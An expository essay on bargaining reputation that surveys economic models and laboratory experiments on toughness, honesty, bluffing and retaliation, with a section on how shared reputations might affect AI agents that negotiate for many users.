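### Why toughness hurts in one market and pays in the other

The two models have partly similar results on scarcity. In Özyurt's model, sellers compete for one buyer, and a seller does worse when he thinks the buyer is stubborn. In Atakan and Ekmekci's unbalanced market, the sellers are the scarce side, and they benefit from toughness.

Özyurt's model and Atakan and Ekmekci's model differ in what buyers know before they meet a seller. Özyurt's buyer sees both posted prices before choosing whom to visit, so he can keep a stubborn seller's offer in reserve while he tries her rival. Atakan and Ekmekci's buyers meet sellers at random and know only how common stubborn sellers are. Each seller therefore has to establish her toughness again with every buyer, and no buyer can avoid her in advance. A buyer who leaves gives up her offer and draws another seller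 from the pool.

An online marketplace could resemble either model, depending on its design. If it shows buyers each agent's terms and history of refusals before they choose whom to contact, they may try other sellers before one with a reputation for toughness. If it assigns counterparts automatically and shows no history, toughness is more likely to delay deals or, when the tough agent is on the scarce side of the market, to raise the price.

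### One reputation in two negotiations

A bargainer may also negotiate with several counterparts at once, each of whom watches the other negotiations. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) ask what a reputation for toughness is worth to a party facing two such counterparts.

In one example, a manufacturer bargains with each of two suppliers over a surplus of 1. Everyone is equally patient, and stubborn types demand 0.6 and never give in. The manufacturer is either stubborn with both suppliers or flexible with both. The probability of being stubborn is 0.05 for the manufacturer, 0.10 for the strong supplier and 0.02 for the weak supplier.

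If neither supplier could observe the other negotiation, these would be two separate wars of attrition. The manufacturer has a weaker reputation than the strong supplier and expects 0.40 from that negotiation. The weak supplier gives in at once with probability 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6, so the manufacturer expects 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52 from the weak supplier and 0.92 in total.

Now suppose each supplier can see any concession in the other negotiation. If the manufacturer gives in to one supplier, the other learns that the manufacturer is flexible, so the manufacturer has to give in there too, and both disputes are settled.

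At first the strong supplier waits, because if the weak supplier gives in, the manufacturer will have a poorer reputation than the strong supplier and may then give in at once. Delay now costs the manufacturer twice as much as before, because it could have 0.4 from each supplier today, but a concession by the weak supplier would still gain it only 0.2. The weak supplier therefore has to give in at twice the usual rate to keep the manufacturer in the contest. If a deal loses 5% of its value daily, that rate is 20% a day instead of 10%.

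The weak supplier's reputation therefore also grows at twice the usual rate as long as he holds out. By the time the strong supplier begins to give in, all three must be equally likely to be stubborn, because they must all run out of flexible types at the same time. The manufacturer's probability of being stubborn takes 6.9 days to rise from 0.05 to 0.10. The weak supplier's would take 8.0 days to rise from 0.02 to 0.10, and he makes up the difference by giving in at the start with probability 0.2, compared with 0.6 in a separate negotiation. So the manufacturer now expects 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, compared with 0.92 before.

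Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's formulas also give the suppliers' payoffs, and the results when the dispute with the strong supplier is worth three times as much:

| | Manufacturer | Strong supplier | Weak supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes, separate | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Equal stakes, linked | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Triple stakes with strong supplier, separate | 1.72 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Triple stakes with strong supplier, linked | 1.60 | 1.42 | 0.45 |

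With equal stakes, the link hurts the manufacturer and the strong supplier and doesn't help the weak supplier. With triple stakes, the weak supplier does gain. The manufacturer now loses so much by waiting that the weak supplier must give in at four times the usual rate to make waiting worthwhile, and the weak supplier's reputation would overtake the manufacturer's. To catch up, the manufacturer must give in to both suppliers at the start about a quarter of the time. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that small creditors who hold out in a government debt crisis, or a small union bargaining alongside a large one, may benefit in the same way.

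The link matters only if one opponent has a stronger reputation for stubbornness than both other parties. Otherwise, the central party gets what it would have got in separate negotiations. If the central party has the weakest reputation of the three, its total is also unchanged, but the stronger opponent loses and the weaker one gains. The central party loses when its reputation lies between theirs, as in the example, and it never gains from the link. With equal stakes, only the ratios of the reputations matter, so the loss of 0.08 would be the same if all three parties were a hundred times less likely to be stubborn.

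Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser describe this as overturning the prediction that toughness pays. That is true of the comparison between linked and separate negotiations, but within linked negotiations the manufacturer would still do better with a tougher reputation. By the same formulas, raising its reputation from 0.05 to 0.07 would raise its payoff from 0.84 to 0.92. At 0.10 it would match the strong supplier, the link would stop mattering, and it would expect 0.96. Linking does, however, make a small amount of toughness less valuable. With equal stakes, the manufacturer gains nothing from its reputation until it exceeds about 0.045, compared with 0.02 in separate negotiations.

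The result also seems to contradict Schelling, whose union used its other negotiations as a reason not to concede, and Kreps and Wilson, whose chain store fought one rival to deter the next. The chain store case differs mainly in the opponents, who had no reputation for toughness of their own and each faced the store only once. The manufacturer's suppliers may also be stubborn, and they can wait.

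### Later deals, hidden terms and more opponents

In one extension, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser have the central party settle with one opponent before it starts bargaining with the other, and having the best reputation no longer protects it. Suppose each supplier is stubborn with probability 0.10 and the manufacturer with probability 0.12. The manufacturer would expect about 0.87 in total whether the negotiations were separate or linked and simultaneous. If it must deal with the suppliers in turn, it gives in at the start with probability 0.17 and expects only 0.80. Delay in the first negotiation hurts the manufacturer more when a second is still to come, so the first supplier has to give in faster to keep the manufacturer willing to wait. His reputation then grows faster too, and the manufacturer's has to catch up.

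In another extension, an outsider can see that the other two have reached a deal but not who gave in. Hiding who gave in works against the central party, because stubborn parties never concede and any deal is therefore some evidence that the central party did. When all three start with equal reputations, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find an equilibrium in which the central party sometimes gives in immediately. Both opponents gain, while the central party's payoff stays the same. If the central party started with a slightly better reputation than theirs, it would be worse off.

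They also numerically solved one example with three opponents and stubborn demands of 0.7. The centre expected 0.900 in total, compared with 0.952 in separate negotiations. The weakest opponent rose from 0.300 to 0.432, while the other two lost. One example can't establish a general rule, but nothing in this one suggests that adding opponents removes the problem.

### A model that bargains for many principals

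Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser write about governments, firms and creditors, so applying their result to AI agents is an inference. A model that bargains for millions of people under one product name looks much like their central party. If counterparts believe that its agents are either all tough or all flexible, one agent's concession over a bicycle could weaken another agent's position in a dispute about a phone bill. The strongest counterpart might be a company whose refund desk never makes exceptions. The product's users could do worse overall than if each agent had a separate reputation, particularly if the product's reputation for toughness lay between those of its strongest and weakest counterparts. Counterparts with little bargaining power of their own might get some of the benefit.

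The analogy may understate the loss. In the theoretical model, one central party bears the full loss from its concessions and considers this when deciding whether to concede. A single user of a shared AI model has little reason to do so, since most of the loss falls on other users. A developer that set one bargaining policy for everyone could take those losses into account, but it would have to stop some users from taking deals they would like.

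Several of the assumptions may fail, however. Principals give their agents different instructions, so a buyer who sees an agent concede may learn more about one seller's price floor than about the AI model. Suppose a buyer thinks any given agent has a 5% chance of being stubborn, and thinks it equally likely that all agents follow one policy or that each follows its own principal's. After seeing one agent concede, he would put the chance that the next is stubborn at 2.5%. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, that chance would fall to zero, which is why one concession there forces another.

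Many deals are also private. If counterparts never learn about each other's deals, the negotiations are separate and the two-party results apply. When a listing changes to "sold" without showing the final price, the situation is closer to the extension with hidden terms, in which the central party can do worse than under full disclosure. Privacy between consumers doesn't help against a large company that bargains with thousands of agents from the same product, because the company sees all their concessions.

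Finally, the suppliers in the model have no outside options, but many of an agent's counterparts do. If those counterparts can do better elsewhere than by accepting the agent's demand, Compte and Jehiel's result suggests that a shared reputation for making that demand would have little value.

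## Theory: why a reputation for honesty pays, and when it makes threats believable

The stubborn players in these models always make the same kind of demand, which hurts them when circumstances change. For example, a seller who never goes below $90 loses every buyer who can only afford $80. A seller known for keeping her word can instead name a different price each time and, if buyers believe her, hold to it as firmly as a stubborn seller would.

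### A firm that announces its quality

*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a firm that meets a long line of customers, each of whom deals with it only once. Before each sale, the firm learns whether high quality will be cheap or expensive to supply, then announces which quality it intends to supply. The customer hears the announcement and can find out whether the firm kept its word in the past, but sees neither the firm's costs nor what it promised earlier customers.

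In their main example, a customer gains 2 if he buys high quality and loses 2 if he buys low quality, so he buys only if he thinks high quality is more likely than not. The firm earns 1 by selling him high quality when its costs are low and loses 1 when they are high. Selling him low quality earns it 2 either way, so it is always tempted to cheat. If he doesn't buy, the firm can supply low quality and break even.

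Suppose costs are low 70% of the time. A firm known for always supplying high quality loses its customers for good after a single lapse, so it has to supply high quality even when costs are high, taking a loss on three sales out of ten. It earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 on average. A firm known for honesty announces high quality when costs are low and low quality when they are high. Customers buy only when it announces high quality, so it earns close to 0.7 on average. If costs were low only half the time, the reputation for quality would be worth nothing, but the reputation for honesty would still be worth 0.5.

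Unlike a commitment type, the honest firm here chooses its announcements to make as much money as it can, and its only constraint is that it must do what it has announced. An opportunistic firm has no such constraint, but if it is patient, it can secure the same 0.7 by keeping its word.

### Why customers need some doubt about what the firm can do

However, honesty may earn the firm nothing if customers know that it can always supply either quality. Suppose they believe that only an opportunistic firm would promise high quality, and that it would break the promise. Nobody buys after such a promise, so an honest firm would lose money by making one and keeping it. Honest and opportunistic firms therefore both announce low quality and supply it. Both have a perfect record of keeping their word, so customers can't use the record to tell them apart.

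This outcome no longer holds if the firm occasionally has no choice about quality. A contractor may be too ill to do good work, or may face an inspection that makes bad work too risky. An honest firm that can supply only high quality has to announce high quality, so customers can no longer treat that announcement as proof of dishonesty. A customer who still refuses to buy must think there is a good chance that the firm will break its word. When the firm keeps its word, later customers trust it more. As in the chain-store models, this can happen only a limited number of times before customers stop doubting the firm.

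Suppose customers initially put the chance that the firm is honest at one in ten, and the firm is restricted to high quality 1% of the time and to low quality another 1%. The bound that Fudenberg and colleagues derive then allows about 460 periods of distrust on average, and a patient enough firm is sure of earning at least 0.67 per customer. If each restriction applied 10% of the time, the bound would fall to about 45 periods, but the guaranteed payoff would fall to 0.42. Waiting this long is feasible for a business with thousands of customers but not for someone selling a few bicycles a year.

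The published version, *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022), allows for promises that a firm means to keep but may be unable to. In 1992 the manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses at foreign businesses it had recently bought wiped out the surplus. A firm in this position may break its promise, and even an honest firm's reputation can be expected to decline for a while. The result still holds if the firm nearly always knows, when it makes the announcement, what it will be able to do. It also holds if customers hear about past conduct through unreliable word of mouth.

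A fuller record can hurt the firm. If customers see every past announcement and action, they may draw conclusions from what the firm promised as well as from whether it kept the promise. Fudenberg and colleagues construct an example in which honest firms usually announce low quality. In one phase, when a firm promises high quality and delivers it, customers halve the odds they assign to its being honest. An opportunistic firm ends up earning 1.75 per period, whereas a credible commitment would have earned it nearly 2. This is only one possible equilibrium, but it suggests that a marketplace might do better to publish how often an agent kept its word than its full negotiating history.

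### A tough demand from an honest seller

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei don't model haggling, so the implications for bargaining given here are derived from their argument. The bicycle seller's "announcement" is a statement such as "I will refuse anything under $90", and she keeps her word by refusing any lower offer.

Suppose she sells many bicycles, each worth $60 to her. Seven buyers in ten would pay up to $100 and the rest up to $80, and she can tell which is which from their messages. Each buyer can pay what she asks or make a single offer of $75. A seller known for never going below $90 gains $30 from each richer buyer and loses the others, for an average of $21 per buyer. An honest seller asks the richer buyers for $90 and the poorer ones for $75, and they all believe her. She averages 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 15, or $25.50. A seller nobody believes gets $75 from everyone and averages $15.

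So an honest agent can benefit from making a tough demand without being tough in every negotiation. But she has to carry out what she announces. If a richer buyer offers $75 anyway, the honest seller must refuse, just as a stubborn type would, and give up the $15 she would have gained.

If buyers think that only bluffers say "$90 or nothing", honest sellers will avoid saying it and the belief will persist. It helps if sellers sometimes really can't accept less, perhaps because a dealer has offered $89, and buyers know this.

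A bargainer's record also grows differently from the firm's. A buyer who pays a seller $90 never finds out whether the seller would have refused $75, so her record improves only when someone doubts her and she turns down a lower offer. This may not matter much, since she needs the evidence only when people doubt her, but others have to hear about the refusal.

The argument is limited because the model assumes that each partner deals with the firm only once and has no reputation of its own to protect. A company that will face the same agent again could refuse a credible demand to discourage future ones. And if both sides are known for keeping their word and announce incompatible demands, neither can retreat, so they deadlock just as two stubborn parties would.

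The argument also concerns stated intentions. Fudenberg and colleagues chose to study announced actions partly because outsiders often can't check a claim about hidden facts afterwards. Their result fails when the customer's payoff depends on a fact that only the firm knows. A buyer deciding whether to pay $90 needs to know only whether the seller will refuse $75. If he is also worried about a cracked frame, her record of holding to her prices isn't enough for him to decide.

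### What a caught bluff costs

The political scientist Anne Sartori argued in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) that honesty makes threats between states effective. Threats are easy to make, and a state that would not fight has an obvious reason to say it would. In her theory, when other states catch a state bluffing, they are less likely to believe its next threat, so it loses some of its power to deter. States therefore tell the truth most of the time to keep their diplomacy useful, and bluff when the temptation is greatest.

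Sartori contrasts this with a reputation for resolve, which is close to what toughness means here. If resolve is what counts, a state that backs down over a minor issue invites challenges over major ones, so it may have to fight for things it doesn't much want. If honesty is what counts, it can openly concede the minor issue at no cost to its credibility. The two reputations respond differently to the same conduct, as the bicycle seller's case shows:

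| What the seller says and does | Reputation for toughness | Reputation for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Says she will refuse $75, and refuses it | Improves | Improves |
| Says she will refuse $75, and takes it | Suffers | Suffers |
| Says she would take $75, and takes it | Suffers | Improves |
| Says she would take $75, then insists on $90 | Improves | Suffers |

A rough calculation shows when she would gain by bluffing. Suppose she sells one bicycle a week. In half of all weeks a dealer offers her $80, so she really will refuse $75. If buyers believe her in those weeks, she gets $90 instead of $80, so being believed is worth an average of $5 a week. In the other weeks the dealer offers only $60, and she would take $75. If she says she would refuse it, four buyers in five pay $90, and the fifth offers $75, sees her accept it and tells everyone. The bluff gains her $12 on average, but it carries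 a one-in-five chance of losing her $5 a week for as long as people remember. She comes out ahead if they forget within 12 weeks. A seller who will be gone by then, or whose agent can start again under a new name, has little reason to be honest.

### Being known to retaliate only when provoked

An effective threat also includes a promise to leave the other side alone if it complies, and the other side has to believe that promise. Schelling wrote in 1966 that "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances". A record of retaliation may not provide them. If an agent has left bad reviews for half its buyers, a new buyer may conclude that it punishes cheats, which gives him a reason to behave. But he may instead conclude that it punishes people at random, in which case behaving well wouldn't protect him.

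Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, ask when a patient player can become known for retaliating only when provoked, even though outsiders see the retaliation but not the reason for it. In each period, a new opponent either cooperates or attacks. The player gets a private, slightly unreliable signal of the opponent's move, then decides whether to fight.

Suppose the signal is right 95% of the time. After signs of cooperation, the player earns 1 by doing nothing and 0.4 by fighting, so it loses 0.6 by fighting. After signs of an attack, it earns 0.3 by doing nothing and 0 by fighting, so it loses only 0.3. A rational player that wants to fight a certain number of times will therefore fight after signs of an attack, when it loses less. Opponents can work this out, so they interpret a history of fighting as justified retaliation. Luo and Wolitzky prove that a patient player then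 earns at least 0.95, the payoff it gets when opponents cooperate because they expect to be punished for attacking.

Now suppose fighting a cooperative opponent lowers a player's payoff by only 0.2, perhaps because such opponents don't fight back. A rational player would rather fight them than attackers, so its history of fighting deters nobody. If players committed to fair retaliation are rare, the rational player earns only about 0.34, roughly what it would get by never responding to attacks. In general, let *x* be the payoff from fighting after signs of cooperation and *y* the payoff from tolerating an apparent attack. The reputation works if *x* + *y* is below 1 and fails if it is above 1.

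Opponents may think the player could be of a kind that fights at random, just as often as one that retaliates fairly. The record can't rule this out, but the result still holds as long as they consider fair retaliation much more likely.

For a bargaining agent, this means that it should lose more by posting an unfair bad review than a fair one. A marketplace could do this by letting buyers appeal and penalising agents that lose the appeal. A program that can post complaints for free about anyone is on the borderline, with *x* + *y* equal to 1, and neither result covers it. Even an agent that retaliates only when it believes it has been provoked will punish one in twenty of the buyers who behaved well if its signal is right 95% of the time.

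### Weak claims and ultimatums

Threats can also be dishonest about facts. Someone who writes "refund me or I will take you to arbitration" may intend to go while knowing that the claim is bad. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2025) adds such threats to Abreu and Gul's war of attrition. Each side's demand is either justified or not, and only that side knows which. A justified claimant issues an ultimatum as soon as he gets the chance, for example when he finds a lawyer or the right document, while an unjustified one can bluff with an ultimatum at any time.

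Say a customer and a company are dividing $100 and each demands $70. Whoever gives in gets $30 and the other gets $70, so they are fighting over the $40 difference. Issuing an ultimatum costs the customer $10, and contesting it costs the company $16. The arbitrator sides with a justified party against an unjustified one, and with the company if neither is justified.

In equilibrium, 40% of ultimatums are bluffs. At that rate the company is indifferent between contesting an ultimatum and giving in, because contesting costs $16 and has a 40% chance of saving $40. The company gives in to 25% of ultimatums, which makes the customer indifferent about bluffing, because a bluff costs $10 and has a 25% chance of gaining an extra $40. The customer stops bluffing once the company is at least 75% likely to be justified, because too few companies would then give in.

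It might seem that the option to threaten could only help the customer. But once he has it, failing to use it looks like weakness. Ekmekci and Zhang find that access to ultimatums helps an unjustified claimant only if his reputation is middling, and sometimes not even then. With the figures above and very frequent opportunities, he gains only if the company starts out thinking he is between 60% and 75% likely to be justified. When justified claims are rare on both sides, access never helps him and often hurts. If both sides lose 5% a day by waiting, and justified claimants get a chance to issue an ultimatum at a rate of 10% a day, his share falls from a half to a third. (This assumes that justified parties make a wide range of demands.)

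California, Illinois and Texas bar lawyers from threatening criminal or disciplinary action to gain an advantage in settlement talks, on the theory that such a threat unfairly benefits the aggressor. But in this model bluffing mainly hurts claimants with good cases, because companies contest three quarters of their ultimatums too.

An agent with a reputation for honesty could help such claimants. If companies knew that it never threatened arbitration over a bad claim, an unjustified company would always give in to its ultimatums. With one company in twenty justified, those ultimatums would succeed 95% of the time instead of 25%. (This is an inference from the example, since Ekmekci and Zhang's claimants have no such agent.) The same agent would be a poor choice for a customer with a bad claim, because the company would soon infer from the lack of an ultimatum that his claim was bad. A principal's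 choice of agent should therefore depend partly on how often she is in the right.

### Being honest most of the time

Full honesty is not always the most profitable reputation. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a sender who advises people on whether to take some action, such as buying. The sender always wants them to take it, even though it is in their interest only some of the time. After each decision, everyone learns whether the advice was true.

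Suppose a dealer has 100 bicycles, 25 good and 75 poor. Customers want only the good ones but can't tell the difference before they buy. He sells 25 if he always tells the truth, and none if he calls every bicycle good, because customers then ignore him. If he could bind himself to a rule, he would describe all the good ones truthfully and lie about a third of the poor ones. Half of the 50 bicycles he recommended would then be good, which is just enough for customers to follow his advice. He would sell twice as many as an honest dealer, and customers would on average do no better than if they had bought nothing.

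Without such a rule, the dealer has to rely on reputation. Mathevet and colleagues suppose customers think he may be a type who lies at a fixed, moderate rate. A rational dealer imitates this type but lies somewhat more often, and his reputation falls after each lie and recovers each time he admits that a bicycle is poor. When his reputation is very high, he exploits it by recommending every bicycle, and customers still believe him. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as possible examples of firms that relaxed their standards at the height of their popularity.

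For a very patient dealer, the result is close to the ideal rule for a long time. But they also find that it is a mistake to imitate a type who lies almost as often as the ideal rule allows. Unless his reputation is extremely high, a dealer who does this earns no more than he could with no reputation, which is at most the 25 sales that full honesty would bring. A dealer who wants to profit from occasional lies therefore has to be noticeably more honest than customers require.

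This is an argument against assuming that the market will reward complete honesty. It depends on customers having no better source of advice than the dealer, who has no rivals in the model. They gain nothing from listening to him, so they would leave for a fully honest rival if there were one.

### The question that honesty makes expensive

A bargainer loses the most by being honest when the other side asks for her reservation value. If the bicycle seller truthfully says that she would take $60, a buyer who would have paid $90 can offer $61. The records that keep the firm and the dealer honest do little to stop her from lying, because a lie about a reservation value is seldom discovered.

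Luo and Wolitzky offer a partial remedy. They show that reputation can keep messages informative even if nobody ever learns the facts behind past messages, as long as lying makes the sender slightly worse off in a suitable way. Listeners then judge the sender by how often she has sent each message. By that logic, buyers should ignore an agent that claims to be at its limit in every sale, but may reasonably believe one that makes the claim in one sale out of four.

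An honest seller can decline to state its reservation value without lying, but its silence can still reveal information. Suppose honest sellers have reservation values of $60, $70, $80 or $90, all equally common. If none of them answered, buyers would guess $75 on average. The sellers at $80 and $90 would rather state their figures than be guessed at $75. Once they do, buyers infer that a silent seller is at $60 or $70, so the seller at $70 speaks up too, and only the one at $60 has a reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. It happens only because buyers believe what sellers tell them, so a good reputation for honesty makes a refusal to answer more informative. Ekmekci and Zhang's claimant has the same problem when he fails to issue an ultimatum.

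The seller can avoid this by never answering, even when the truth would help her. If buyers know that this is her rule, they learn nothing from her silence. But then she can't mention the $89 offer from a dealer in the weeks when she has one, and she will be tempted to make an exception. Buyers would find the rule more convincing if it were built into an agent and she couldn't easily override it, particularly if every agent of the same make followed it. She could also give vague answers. Mathevet and colleagues quote Alan Greenspan, who told Congress soon after becoming chairman of the Federal Reserve that he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence".

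She can also answer a question about her limit with a statement of intent, such as "I won't sell it for less than $90 today", and then stick to it. This keeps her reservation value private but can lose her sales. In the earlier example, seven in ten buyers would pay $100 and the rest $80. If she can no longer tell them apart, holding honestly to $90 gains her $21 per buyer on average, because she loses those who would pay only $80. If she says the same thing but quietly drops to $75 for anyone who walks away, she averages $25.50 until buyers find out. After that, they all walk away and wait for the lower price, and she averages $15. Honesty therefore earns her $4.50 less per buyer than a lie that works, but $6 more than a lie that everybody expects.

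## Laboratory experiments with human negotiators

In models of reputation, people draw sensible conclusions from a record of refusals or kept promises. Experimenters can test whether real people do this by controlling what each bargainer knows about the other and paying both according to the deals they reach. The participants are mostly students and the sums are usually small, so these experiments show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

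### When proposers can see past refusals

In the ultimatum game, two people divide a sum of money. The proposer makes one offer, which the responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Most people reject offers below a quarter of the sum, even though a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount.

Fehr and Fischbacher, in *The nature of human altruism* (2003), used this game to test whether people would give up earnings to gain a reputation for toughness. Participants divided 10 units in each of ten rounds, and proposers met a new responder every round. Before each offer, the responder stated the smallest amount they would accept. In one condition, the proposer could see how the responder had treated earlier offers. In the other, the proposer did not have this information.

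When past rejections were hidden, responders would accept offers as low as about 3 units on average. When the same people moved to the condition with visible records, their thresholds immediately rose to more than 4, and proposers had to offer more. For people who played the conditions in the opposite order, thresholds dropped as soon as records were hidden. Of the 94 responders, 82% set a higher threshold when proposers could see their record, and the rest kept theirs roughly constant.

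These responders seem to have understood the logic of Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model. A responder who rejects an offer of 3 units recovers the loss in three rounds if each later proposer offers 1 unit more, so rejecting makes sense in round two but not in round nine.

Other responders may also gain when one responder gives up money by refusing an offer. In another ten-round experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, proposers whose offer had just been rejected raised their next offer by 7% of the sum, although that offer went to a different person.

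The toughness in these games was fairly modest. A threshold a little above 4 is less than half of the 10 units, and most people regard an equal split as fair. Responders were therefore becoming known for insisting on close to a fair share, and the result doesn't show how proposers would treat someone who always refused anything below 8.

Some evidence suggests that greedy negotiators do worse. Keser, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Bargaining and the Role of Negotiators' Competitiveness*, used a version of the game in which the responder can first request a share. Highly competitive responders asked for so much that proposers offered them less, and highly competitive proposers made low offers that responders often rejected. Both groups earned less than other players. Competitiveness here is a personal disposition, not a reputation, but the experiment shows that hard bargaining can lose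 money even when there is only one sum to divide.

Visible records can also make people more generous. Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment in which donors could help someone who had no way to return the favour. Donors who could gain a reputation helped in 74% of cases, compared with 37% for those who could not. People apparently adjust their behaviour to what their audience rewards, which was refusing low offers in one game and helping in the other.

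### Imitating a stubborn computer

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) recreated Abreu and Gul's war of attrition in the laboratory to study how long two people will hold out against each other, which the ultimatum game cannot show because it allows only one offer. They added computer players programmed to insist on a fixed demand, so that participants had a stubborn type to imitate.

Many participants imitated the stubborn demand, as the theory predicts. Others accommodated it by initially asking for only what it would leave them. But participants made aggressive demands more often, and their conflicts lasted longer, than the model predicts.

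The extra delay matters because the formulas assume that flexible bargainers give in at exactly the predicted rate. In the bicycle sale with equal reputations, that rate is 10% a day, and delay wastes about a fifth of the surplus. If each side gave in at only 5% a day, delay would waste about a third, and the two sides would average 0.33 each, less than the 0.4 that either could have had by conceding at the start. People who hold out longer than the model predicts may therefore be worse off for trying to look tough.

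Embrey and his co-authors think the model is most useful where the reason some bargainers are obstinate is well established, as it was in their laboratory. A buyer on Facebook Marketplace has to guess why a seller is obstinate.

### When a tough label makes people withhold information

Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002), in *Tough guys finish last*, found that a reputation for hard bargaining can hurt a negotiator. They randomly paired relative novices with more experienced negotiators to bargain by email, and told half the novices that their counterpart was an expert in distributive negotiation. This reputation was fictitious, so the experiment isolates the effect of the novices' beliefs.

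The novices who received this warning were more suspicious of their counterpart's intentions. They used more tactics to claim value and fewer to find useful trades, and their pairs created less total value than pairs in the control group. The experienced negotiators normally used their skill to get more for themselves, but those labeled tough lost this advantage.

A later series of studies by Tinsley and O'Connor added a cooperative label. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's summary, negotiators with a tough reputation did worse than those whose reputation was unknown, and negotiators with a cooperative reputation did better than either. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, explains that people who expected a competitive counterpart withheld more about their interests, needs and priorities. People who expected a cooperative one shared this information, and both sides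 got better deals even if only one had the cooperative reputation. Negotiators didn't exploit cooperative counterparts, though the researchers had expected some to do so.

In the bicycle sale, adding delivery would raise the surplus from $40 to $50. A buyer who has heard that the seller drives hard bargains may not mention delivery, fearing that she will charge him the full $15 it is worth to him. She would get $25 from an even split of $50, but she would need 62.5% of $40 to get the same amount without delivery. The experts in Tinsley's experiment could not keep even the larger share that their skill usually brought them.

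But the two labels covered more than toughness. INSEAD Knowledge describes the cooperative negotiator as a trustworthy problem solver and the competitive one as someone who uses power to get a better deal. An agent that never lies, readily discusses delivery and refuses to go below $90 fits neither description. The experiments show that it is bad to be known as someone who will use information against people, but they don't show the same for a reputation for holding to a price.

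Tinsley's and Fehr's experiments differed in important ways, so their conclusions about the same trait are not necessarily contradictory. When there is only a fixed sum to divide, the proposer has no information that would enlarge it, so a wary proposer can do little except offer more. In a negotiation over several issues, a wary counterpart protects himself by saying less, which shrinks the surplus.

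The participants also received different kinds of information. Fehr and Fischbacher's proposers saw a record of real refusals, from which they could work out what offer would succeed. Tinsley's novices heard only a general description, which gave them reason to be careful but didn't help them decide what to offer. For example, a buyer can work out roughly what to pay from reading that a seller has refused $75, $80 and $85, but not from reading that she is "a tough negotiator".

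No experiment described here varied the number of issues and the kind of information separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. A useful test would have people bargain over several issues while seeing each other's actual histories, including refusals on price and trades on other terms. Until someone runs that test, the safest reading is that a tough record helps most in a sale where only price is left to settle.

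### What happens when a lie comes out

In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) studied honesty by letting bargainers send each other messages. They put 220 business students into anonymous pairs, and each pair played four ultimatum games with sums of $27, $47, $25 and $13. A responder who rejected an offer got an outside option of between $1 and $5. In some pairs only the proposer knew the sum and could lie about it, and in some only the responder knew the outside option and could lie about that.

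Participants thought they would play only two games. After the second, some of them learned the true figures, and the experimenters then announced that there was time for two more games with the same partner. Some liars therefore had to bargain again with partners who knew they had lied.

Most people did not lie. Proposers deceived their partners in 60 of 440 opportunities and responders in 61. But 48 of the proposers' deceptions were outright lies, such as giving a false figure for the sum, compared with 23 of the responders'.

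The results of the third game for pairs in which the responder had not known the sum were as follows:

| Did the proposer deceive in games 1 or 2? | Did the responder learn the true sums? | Average offer in game 3 | Offers accepted | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 36% | 11 |
| Yes | No | 45% | 79% | 14 |
| No | Yes | 47% | 77% | 30 |
| No | No | 45% | 82% | 19 |

Exposed liars offered half the money on average, and responders still rejected most of their offers. However, the groups were very small. The 36% acceptance rate represents 4 of 11 offers, and the 79% rate represents 11 of 14. The test of whether exposure hurt liars more than honest proposers fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

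Punishing liars also cost responders money. Those who had discovered a lie earned $6.45 on average in the third game, while those who had been deceived without knowing it earned $11.05. Boles and her co-authors attribute the rejections to emotion. An agent that bargains only for money might not punish a past lie, in which case liars would have less to fear from agents than from people.

A rough calculation suggests that, with only one later game at stake, lying would pay if the chance of exposure was below about one half. In the $47 game, responders who didn't know the sum received offers of 38% or 39%, compared with 45% for those who did, so keeping the sum secret gained a proposer about $3. In the third game, liars made about $4.50 on average if their partner had found out about the lie and about $11 if not, so exposure cost them about $6. The calculation overstates the value of lying,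 because a proposer who kept quiet about the sum would have gained some of the $3 anyway.

Responders also did well by staying silent. When proposers knew the responder's outside option, they offered an average of 41% of the sum. When they did not know it and would never learn it, they offered 47%. The real outside options were low, but proposers knew only that they could be anything from $1 to $8, and this uncertainty seems to have made them more generous. The result is encouraging for an honest agent that declines to state its reservation value. Proposers do not seem to have taken silence as a sign of a low outside option, as they might in theory, perhaps because they were not sure that a responder with a good one would honestly announce it.

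Participants seem to have judged honesty and toughness separately, so a bargainer can apparently get a reputation for dishonesty without also getting one for toughness. On a nine-point scale, proposers rated deceptive responders lower than honest ones for believability (5.0 against 6.5) and trustworthiness (5.7 against 6.6). But neither proposers nor responders rated deceivers significantly less cooperative or more competitive.

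Boles and colleagues also found no reward for toughness. Responders who rejected the first offer earned $20.00 in the second game, compared with $22.63 for those who accepted, even though the rejected and accepted offers had been almost the same size. This seems to conflict with Fehr and Fischbacher's result, but the students in this study had much less reason to build a reputation for toughness, because they did not know which role they would have in the next game, or even that there would be a third and fourth. A partner who saw a rejection also had less reason to read it as a policy.

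### Costs that come after the deal

A bargainer may get a good price but damage future dealings with the other party. In *Social Costs of Setting High Aspirations in Competitive Negotiation* (Lai, 2013), 134 undergraduates bargained over a single price. Some buyers were instructed to set ambitious targets and others to set modest ones. The ambitious buyers got better prices, but their sellers liked them less and were less willing to cooperate with them in future. The sellers then divided some money in a dictator game, in which the other person cannot refuse the split, and gave less to the ambitious buyers.

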